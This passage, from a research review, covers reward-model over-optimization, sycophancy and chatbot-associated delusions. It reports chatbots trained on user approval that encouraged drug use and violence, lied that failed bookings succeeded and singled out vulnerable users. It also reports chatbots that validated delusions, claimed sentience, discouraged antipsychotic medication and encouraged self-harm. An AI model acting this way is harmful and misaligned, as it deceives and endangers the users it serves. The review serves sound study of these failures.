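The decline starts slowly. At twice the peak's KL distance, the model in this example has lost only about 7% of its best reward, which a developer could easily miss. By a KL distance of 80, it has lost more than a third. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising. It eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so it would about double between KL distances of 20 and 80. The formula also implies that all the gains disappear at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance, whatever the coefficients.

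The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. A simple quadratic fitted those results about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact equation.

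Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the true reward and reduced over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments yielded no explicit law for the amount of data, so developers cannot use them to work out how many comparisons they need. A larger language model reached its peak at nearly the same distance as a smaller one, which is mildly reassuring about more capable systems. Though the KL penalty is the usual defence, it had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true reward at any given distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their settings.

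The main experiment had no human raters and measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one. More data reduces that error but would not remove a bias towards flattery that most raters share.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The gap between approval and benefit is the subject of an experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots directly on ratings from simulated users, in four settings where a harmful answer could earn a better rating than a good one:

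- In therapy conversations, users described a strong urge towards something like drug use, theft or violence, and approved when the chatbot supported it.
- In travel bookings, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
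- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions and liked agreement.

Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The chatbot under training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. A copy of the same model usually played the user too, but the researchers found it unrealistic in that role in the advice setting and used GPT-4o-mini there.

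The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), suits thumbs ratings because it needs only individual answers marked good or bad. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two turns. The researchers then trained it to make responses from conversations with especially high ratings more likely and responses from those with especially low ratings less likely. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped improving.

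Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use and violence and gave advice on how to carry them out. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to discourage users from taking the trip. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and more users then made those choices. Political sycophancy was high before training and rose further, until the chatbot agreed with the most extreme views. The researchers saw similar increases in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

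Not every user in a therapy conversation wants encouragement to do harm, so the researchers also divided users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful support, and others, who did not. Clues in the users' background descriptions suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while treating almost everyone else properly. The effect depended little on the exact clue and persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

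Simple arithmetic explains why the training favours such a split. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98 of them, but one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100. A company that watches the average approval rate would see a rise of just two percentage points, although every vulnerable user now gets harmful advice.

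The researchers tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.
- They had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly the best.

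In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but also made it more likely to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could recognize harmful answers well enough, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through.

Ordinary tests would have given little warning of the harmful behaviour. The researchers ran their trained chatbots on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a standard toxicity test, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. The sycophancy test that OpenAI promised after April could also miss flattery that only certain users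 receive. An AI judge did recognize the more blatant behaviour when given conversations like those used in training, so a developer with access to that data can detect more of it than an outsider can.

When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with the human habit. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches its answer, so this result does not establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate users.

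The result follows partly from the set-up, since a sufficiently powerful training method will learn harmful behavior if simulated users reward it. It was less predictable that a simple method would overcome a model's safety training so quickly, or learn to single out such a small minority of users. The experiment did not measure how many real users would reward harmful advice or how clearly they would reveal that tendency. The simulated users also could not suffer the later consequences of bad advice. And a company such as OpenAI combines approval with other rewards, whereas these chatbots learned from approval alone unless the researchers added a remedy.

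Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not use real users, and argue that repeated deployment would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which RLHF led models to mislead real human raters about factual and coding questions. Those raters were not asking for themselves, and a model normally has no information about who will rate it, so it cannot target a rater's particular weaknesses as it can a user's.

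A related worry is that a model rewarded for flattery might go on to tamper with the reward itself. According to Williams and colleagues, Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on a carefully designed series of tasks, and saw sycophancy lead to more serious tampering only in very rare cases. The later findings that Williams and colleagues report concern less extreme behaviour. Their own chatbots often carried harmful behaviour from one of the four settings into another, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models trained to exploit one faulty reward exploited others too. So harmful behaviour can spread between tasks, but that is far from evidence that an ordinary flattering chatbot will start to interfere with its own training.

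### How people respond to a flattering adviser

Experiments with people support the claim that users approve of answers that may serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 AI models with humans and then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. They examined what they call social sycophancy, meaning approval of the user's actions or self-image. Tests of factual agreement can miss it, because a chatbot can flatter someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" by disagreeing with them.

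The comparison used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. Among each model's responses that took a clear position, the researchers measured the share that explicitly endorsed the user's action. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. That figure appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

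The researchers chose only Reddit posts in which the forum had found the writer in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. In one Reddit case described by The Decoder, a visitor to a park with no bins had left rubbish hanging on a tree. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

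Overall, models in the *Science* study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an October 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a figure of 50% and included only two of the experiments with people, which had 1,604 participants. The journal version adds a third experiment, and its main findings are the same.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts that the Reddit forum had judged against the writer. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, and then wrote to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like), and the other varied its stated source (a person or an AI). In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic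 or critical. The researchers had checked that the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table gives the difference that the sycophantic reply made, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
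| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Neither a friendlier tone nor labeling a reply as coming from an AI made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI.

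An exploratory analysis of participants' messages suggests that the effect may extend beyond their ratings. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages in the critical condition, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which might explain part of the difference.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticized research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive it. Cheng and colleagues partly address this gap. Many of their participants described the sycophantic AI as objective, fair or honest. This makes thumbs ratings a weaker safeguard, since people are unlikely to mark an answer down for flattery when they take it for an impartial opinion.

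The experiments lacked a neutral comparison group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, since people may have become more contrite after criticism as well as more stubborn after praise. In the live chat, nobody had independently judged who was right. Some participants may have had good reason to feel justified, and for them a reply that took their side was not a distortion. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All the participants were in the United States, and ideas about when to apologize differ between cultures.

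Even with those reservations, people in the live chat on average preferred the advice that made them behave worse, by about half a point out of seven. This undermines a simple defence of using approval as a reward, which is that people will mark such advice down. The preference was small, but companies collect millions of ratings, and training can exploit a small preference if it is consistent.

### Ratings in real conversations

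It is harder to establish whether anything similar happens outside experiments, because outsiders cannot see private conversations or their ratings. Anthropic can see both for its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 research on sycophancy.

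The researchers looked for signs that a conversation might disempower the user, meaning that it might lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When checked, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read only summaries of grouped conversations.

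Severe cases were rare. The most common type was severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance when the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

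In most of the conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, the chatbot seemed to flatter the user by validating what they already believed. It rarely invented things outright. Typically the user asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the problem grew as the conversation continued.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual rather than potential harm. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that users regretted an action in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of beliefs that the chatbot had validated. Others regretted sending messages that it had drafted. These rates are probably too low, because many people never return to a chatbot to report what happened.

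Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when the user had acted on the chatbot's advice in a way that did not reflect their values, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. People seem to rate a conversation down once they notice the harm, and false beliefs are hard to notice for the people who hold them.

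These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who discuss personal troubles may also rate more generously than people whose code does not run. The researchers found the same pattern within different subject areas, which makes that explanation less likely. But a rating covers a whole conversation and may reflect some other part of it, and only some users leave ratings. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm rose over the year, especially around June 2025, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from new models and how much from changes in who left ratings.

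A further test suggests that a developer need not pass its users' preference for disempowering answers on to the chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers and used best-of-n sampling to optimize the replies against a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger optimization did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. The reward model apparently did not favor them as the users' thumbs ratings clearly did, but it did not penalize them either. The result therefore supports the tuning-error reading less strongly than a drop in disempowering answers would have, and the prompts were artificial.

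Sharma and colleagues relate their findings to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues predicted. They suggest that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it, even if the AI has distorted their judgement, so that economically important work slowly stops reflecting human values. They stress that this loss would be more permanent and structural than anything they measured, and the rates they found, well below one in a thousand, are at most a very early sign of it.

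Like the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the Claude study covers each person only briefly. It treats every conversation separately, so it cannot follow a user from one to the next. Repeated flattery might do more damage as false beliefs accumulate, or less as people grow bored with it or hear other opinions from friends. A single session cannot show which, so it cannot test OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. It also cannot establish that flattery "promotes dependence", as the title of the *Science* paper puts it, because the participants said only that they were more likely to come back.

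## Delusions reinforced by chatbots

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. In 2025 newspapers began using the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for cases where people developed outlandish beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most of these people have delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Unlike the Claude study, much of the evidence on delusions comes from following individual people over weeks or months.

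### How a delusional spiral develops

Most reported cases begin with ordinary use. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a common course in which someone uses a chatbot for practical tasks and then asks it more personal questions. The chatbot's agreement strengthens a mistaken belief, and a feedback loop begins. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports three themes that psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his colleagues found in such cases: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI is sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it.

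Chatbots often validate a user's idea and elaborate on it in the same message. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They noticed that the chatbot often restated a user's idea, extended it, and added that the user was unique and the idea had grand implications. In one log, it said an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". This gives the user a bigger claim to pursue. The praise can also influence later replies, because the chatbot produces each one from the conversation so far.

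A new conversation normally starts without that text, but memory features or users themselves can carry the story over. One person in the logs asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into many later conversations.

Safeguards also weaken as a conversation grows. In 2025, after the parents of the teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) measured the effect by giving various models excerpts of up to 20 messages from real conversations and asking for the next reply. When 350 earlier messages were added, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts in 41.1% of cases, up from 30.0%. Each extra 100 messages also made delusional replies, such as endorsing a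 delusion or claiming to be sentient, about four percentage points more common. That estimate accounts for how often the chatbot had behaved this way earlier in the conversation.

### The Toronto recruiter

In one of the best-documented delusional spirals, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed 300 hours of his conversation with the chatbot.

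The man became convinced that his formula could also power inventions such as a force-field vest and a levitation beam. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT advised him to warn national security agencies about the danger. An idea that only a specialist could have checked had become what seemed to him an emergency that he had a duty to act on.

A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation thought the man appeared to be having a manic episode with psychotic features. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, in which people sleep little, talk a lot and may form grandiose beliefs. It is unclear whether ChatGPT detected any signs of mania, but it did not mention them.

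The transcript is good evidence of what the chatbot contributed, including the advice to contact the authorities, but much weaker evidence of what started the episode. Mania could explain why someone would talk to a chatbot for 300 hours, and 300 hours of encouragement could plausibly have helped bring on or prolong mania. The man believed in his formula only briefly, but his recovery doesn't show whether the mania or the chatbot's encouragement came first.

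### The Jacquez and Lines complaints

Two lawsuits against OpenAI describe longer and more damaging episodes in people with earlier diagnoses. Both accounts are allegations.

John Jacquez sued in California in January 2026. According to Soha, a Vietnamese news site that reported on his complaint, he had kept his schizoaffective disorder under control from 2019 to 2024. The disorder combines psychotic symptoms with episodes of mania or depression. In September 2024 he told ChatGPT about a theory of "mathematical cosmology" that he believed he had discovered. His family pointed out that it made no sense, but the chatbot endorsed it, and he withdrew from them.

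According to the complaint, the worst period was in April 2025, after OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to a user's whole conversation history. The chatbot allegedly began to present itself as a sentient spiritual being named Amari, called Jacquez a prophet and declared its love for him. He went without sleep to talk to it, threatened suicide and injured himself, and spent four weeks in hospital. When he told ChatGPT that he was in hospital and had seen the Virgin Mary, it allegedly replied that she had come because he was chosen. Jacquez says he began to doubt the chatbot in August 2025, when GPT-5 answered him more coolly and he read about other people's experiences.

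Michael Lines, 34, filed his complaint in San Francisco on 1 July 2026. The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* (2026) reports that he had suffered a traumatic brain injury before doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. He says he repeatedly told GPT-4o that he was taking medication for the disorder. The complaint alleges that the chatbot nevertheless validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, later posed as a divine being, and encouraged him when he said he wanted to die. He attempted suicide and survived. Lines is seeking damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically.

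OpenAI said it was reviewing the Lines filing and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Coverage of both suits dates from around the time of filing and reports no court findings. Jacquez also wanted GPT-4o taken off the market. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, but whatever its reasons, the retirement does not establish whether his claims are true.

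If the Jacquez complaint is accurate, ChatGPT was endorsing his theory months before the spring 2025 updates that Altman called too sycophantic. Those updates and the extended memory could have worsened his condition but could not have started the process.

### What journalists and clinicians have counted

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count shows that severe cases exist but not how common they are, because journalists looked for them and the most dramatic stories are the easiest to find. It also doesn't show whether the conversations caused the crises.

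The newspaper later asked people who treat such patients, and more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, most of which were negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Clinicians can judge symptoms better than reporters, but clinicians with a striking case have more reason to reply.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is the most detailed published case report. It describes a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took several drugs at a recreational event, including a large amount of psilocybin. He then slept for about five hours over six nights while talking at length to GPT-4o, and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

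The man gave his doctors a transcript. The chatbot advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly encouraged him. It suggested he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked about mania, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode.

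Other patients also had more than one possible cause:

- Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, describe a young woman in San Francisco who developed psychosis for the first time. The risk factors that Pierre discusses include lack of sleep and very heavy chatbot use.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl with cold symptoms, a slight fever, confusion and total insomnia. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which suggested that she had supernatural powers.
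- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a man of 19 who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings with a chatbot after six weeks of treatment had brought little improvement.

Hospital records provide a denominator, which individual case reports lack. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, and Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told NR Times that part of the increase over time probably came from greater awareness among staff. He also thought many more cases had gone undetected, because the search could find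 only what someone had written down.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, it found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. Seventeen of these 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients who had used AI harmlessly.

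People having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been psychiatric inpatients. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. They used categories that nobody has validated clinically, and they relied on what doctors had chosen to record.

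### What the conversation logs contain

Chat logs record what both sides wrote, so they are better evidence of how a delusional spiral works than a doctor's summary or a patient's memory. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 participants, many of whom came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They listed 28 behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient, and used an AI model to mark every message in which one appeared. The model's labels matched the majority judgment of human raters about 78% of the time.

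Moore and colleagues found that users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. They report in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures probably overstate flattery, because they also counted restating what the user had said to show understanding, which therapists also do.

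Some behaviours were associated with longer conversations. After a message that expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to users in crisis. When users wrote about suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help just over half the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm about a tenth of the time. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17% in one passage and a third in another.

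Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used largely the same logs to ask whether the chatbot influenced the user or merely echoed them. In their model, a delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and the effect fades with time. After t turns, the remaining influence of one message is

β · e^(−λt)

β is the initial strength of the influence, λ is how fast it fades, and t is the number of turns taken by the influenced party. The result is in log-odds, so each additional unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The average estimates of β and λ give the following values.

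| Turns later | User on chatbot | Chatbot on user | User on self | Chatbot on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.68 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and faded more slowly, although both effects were close to zero by the time the chatbot's became the larger one. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted much longer. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. The effects built up because new delusional messages arrived before the influence of earlier ones had faded.

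Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. The fit became far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when about 8 would have been enough for conventional significance. This favours mutual reinforcement over a chatbot that only echoes the user, but it does not prove causation, as they acknowledge, because something outside the logs may have driven both sides. The labels record whether a message endorsed a delusion but not how strongly, so if a user's mania was getting worse, the chatbot's replies might reflect this early and predict the user's next messages without having influenced them.

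These log studies and *DelusionEval* all draw on about 19 people who came forward because they felt harmed. Where the model is known, most used GPT-4o. Some had also told their stories to journalists, so the logs and the newspaper cases are not fully independent evidence. The studies lack logs from similar people who came to no harm, so it is unclear which chatbot behaviors are specific to delusional spirals.

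### Simulated users and an ideal reasoner

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot that feeds delusions, so they also simulate the user. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulated conversations in which paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message, and vice versa. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested chatbots in conversations of 12 steps and found that they tended to perpetuate delusions and gave too few safety warnings. A summary of this study in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that the chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user expressed indirectly.

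Psychiatrists at Columbia University tested chatbots with prompts they had written to show clear signs of delusional thinking. According to Columbia Magazine, the chatbots responded appropriately about half the time and otherwise praised the delusions or gave advice on acting on them.

Simulations let researchers repeat a conversation and change one thing at a time, but simulated users have no beliefs that could become delusions. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which built its simulated users from old Reddit posts, notes that its score measures delusion-related language and that a lower score does not necessarily mean weaker delusions.

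*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to isolate the effect of sycophancy on a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could spiral into a false belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. The risk remained when the chatbot could not make false claims, and also when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

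A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user with true statements. Suppose someone thinks a theory has a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. There are five good points in its favour, each of which doubles the odds, and ten against it, each of which halves them. Someone who hears all 15 should end up almost certain that the theory is wrong. But if the chatbot mentions only the five favourable points and the user takes them for a fair selection, the odds rise to 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%.

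The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce a delusional spiral in someone without any mental illness, but it does not estimate how often this happens to real people, who can ask friends or lose interest.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

OpenAI had an early warning of the problem in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not search conversations for psychological distress.

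OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had written detailed guides to the signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking and unhealthy attachment, and to how the model should respond to each. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. It then used a detection system to estimate how often the signs appeared in ChatGPT conversations. It also estimated how much a GPT-5 update had reduced responses that fell short of its guides, compared with the 15 August version.

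| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Passed OpenAI's automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people. Some reports misprint the rate as 0.7%, which would be about 5.6 million. The other two rates each come to about 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding their totals would count some people more than once.

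Some of the 560,000 people who showed "possible signs" may have been false alarms. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if only 0.01% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, it would report a rate of 0.07%, and six out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. The system may also miss people who hide their symptoms. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, and it warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

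The claimed improvements also deserve caution, because OpenAI defined good behaviour, trained the model towards it and built the automated test that measured the result. Clinicians' ratings, a more independent check, also showed a clear improvement, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. None of these figures measures whether users' delusions weakened.

Comparing OpenAI's 0.07% with rates of mental illness in the general population tells us little. Widely cited estimates put schizophrenia at about 0.3% of the world's population and bipolar disorder at about 0.5%, but these count people with a long-term illness, most of whom are not in an acute episode in any given week. OpenAI counted signs that appeared in one week's messages, among users who may be younger or healthier than the population as a whole. A person can also be psychotic and never mention it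 to ChatGPT.

Even a perfectly matched comparison with the general population would not show whether ChatGPT caused the episodes. The weekly count would be 560,000 whether ChatGPT had set off half of them or none. A higher rate among ChatGPT users might mean that people in crisis turn to chatbots. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so the estimate cannot show how common such signs were in the spring.

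Other studies have produced strikingly similar percentages, but they counted different things.

| Source | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Aarhus University | about 0.07% | Danish psychiatric patients whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed |
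| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients with a record of chatbot use that worsened psychosis |

Bergson and colleagues measured a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI measured a share of users or messages in ordinary traffic. The two rates therefore cannot confirm each other, however close they are, though Bergson and colleagues write that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's.

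### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

Earlier illness is the most obvious alternative explanation. Jacquez and Lines both had serious diagnoses, and most of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychiatric history, which makes it harder to say how much the chatbots contributed. But a chatbot can still make someone with a history of illness worse, and Jacquez says that he had been stable for five years. Vulnerability is also common, according to mental health professionals who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

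Sleeplessness could be a cause of a delusional episode, a symptom of it or a result of chatbot use. Mania keeps people awake, lack of sleep can make mania worse, and a chatbot is available all night. The timing of drug use is easier to establish. In Shah and Morrin's case, the patient took drugs before the episode and recovered after he had stopped taking them, slept normally and limited his use of chatbots. Because these changes happened together, the case doesn't show which of them helped.

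People have long worked new technology into their delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed they were receiving messages from the radio or television, and argues that chatbots continue this pattern. On that view, the Toronto recruiter's ideas might have centred on something else if he hadn't used a chatbot. But a radio cannot respond to a listener's theory, develop it or recommend whom to call. The paper also acknowledges that a fluent, responsive system is new and that agreeing with delusions is clinically inappropriate.

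It is hard to know what would have happened without a chatbot, but most people would probably have turned elsewhere. People in the early stages of psychosis often search online about their suspicions, and the results may include frightening pages as well as medical advice. Others would have talked to friends or joined an online forum. Some might have seen a doctor sooner, though a chatbot might also have told them to see one, as happened in some of the logged crises.

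Shah and Morrin's patient tried part of this comparison himself by putting the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. A chatbot's influence is also easier to trace in his refusal of medicine than in the onset of an illness, because he gave a chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing. But he refused olanzapine again during a later hospital stay, when he had agreed to stay off chatbots, so he might have refused it the first time without any advice.

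*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The evidence does fall short of proof, but chatbots probably made some episodes worse, because the logs contain repeated encouragement, the two-way model fits those logs better, and several patients acted on what the chatbot told them. The evidence that chatbots often cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker.

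### How much of the harm comes from sycophancy

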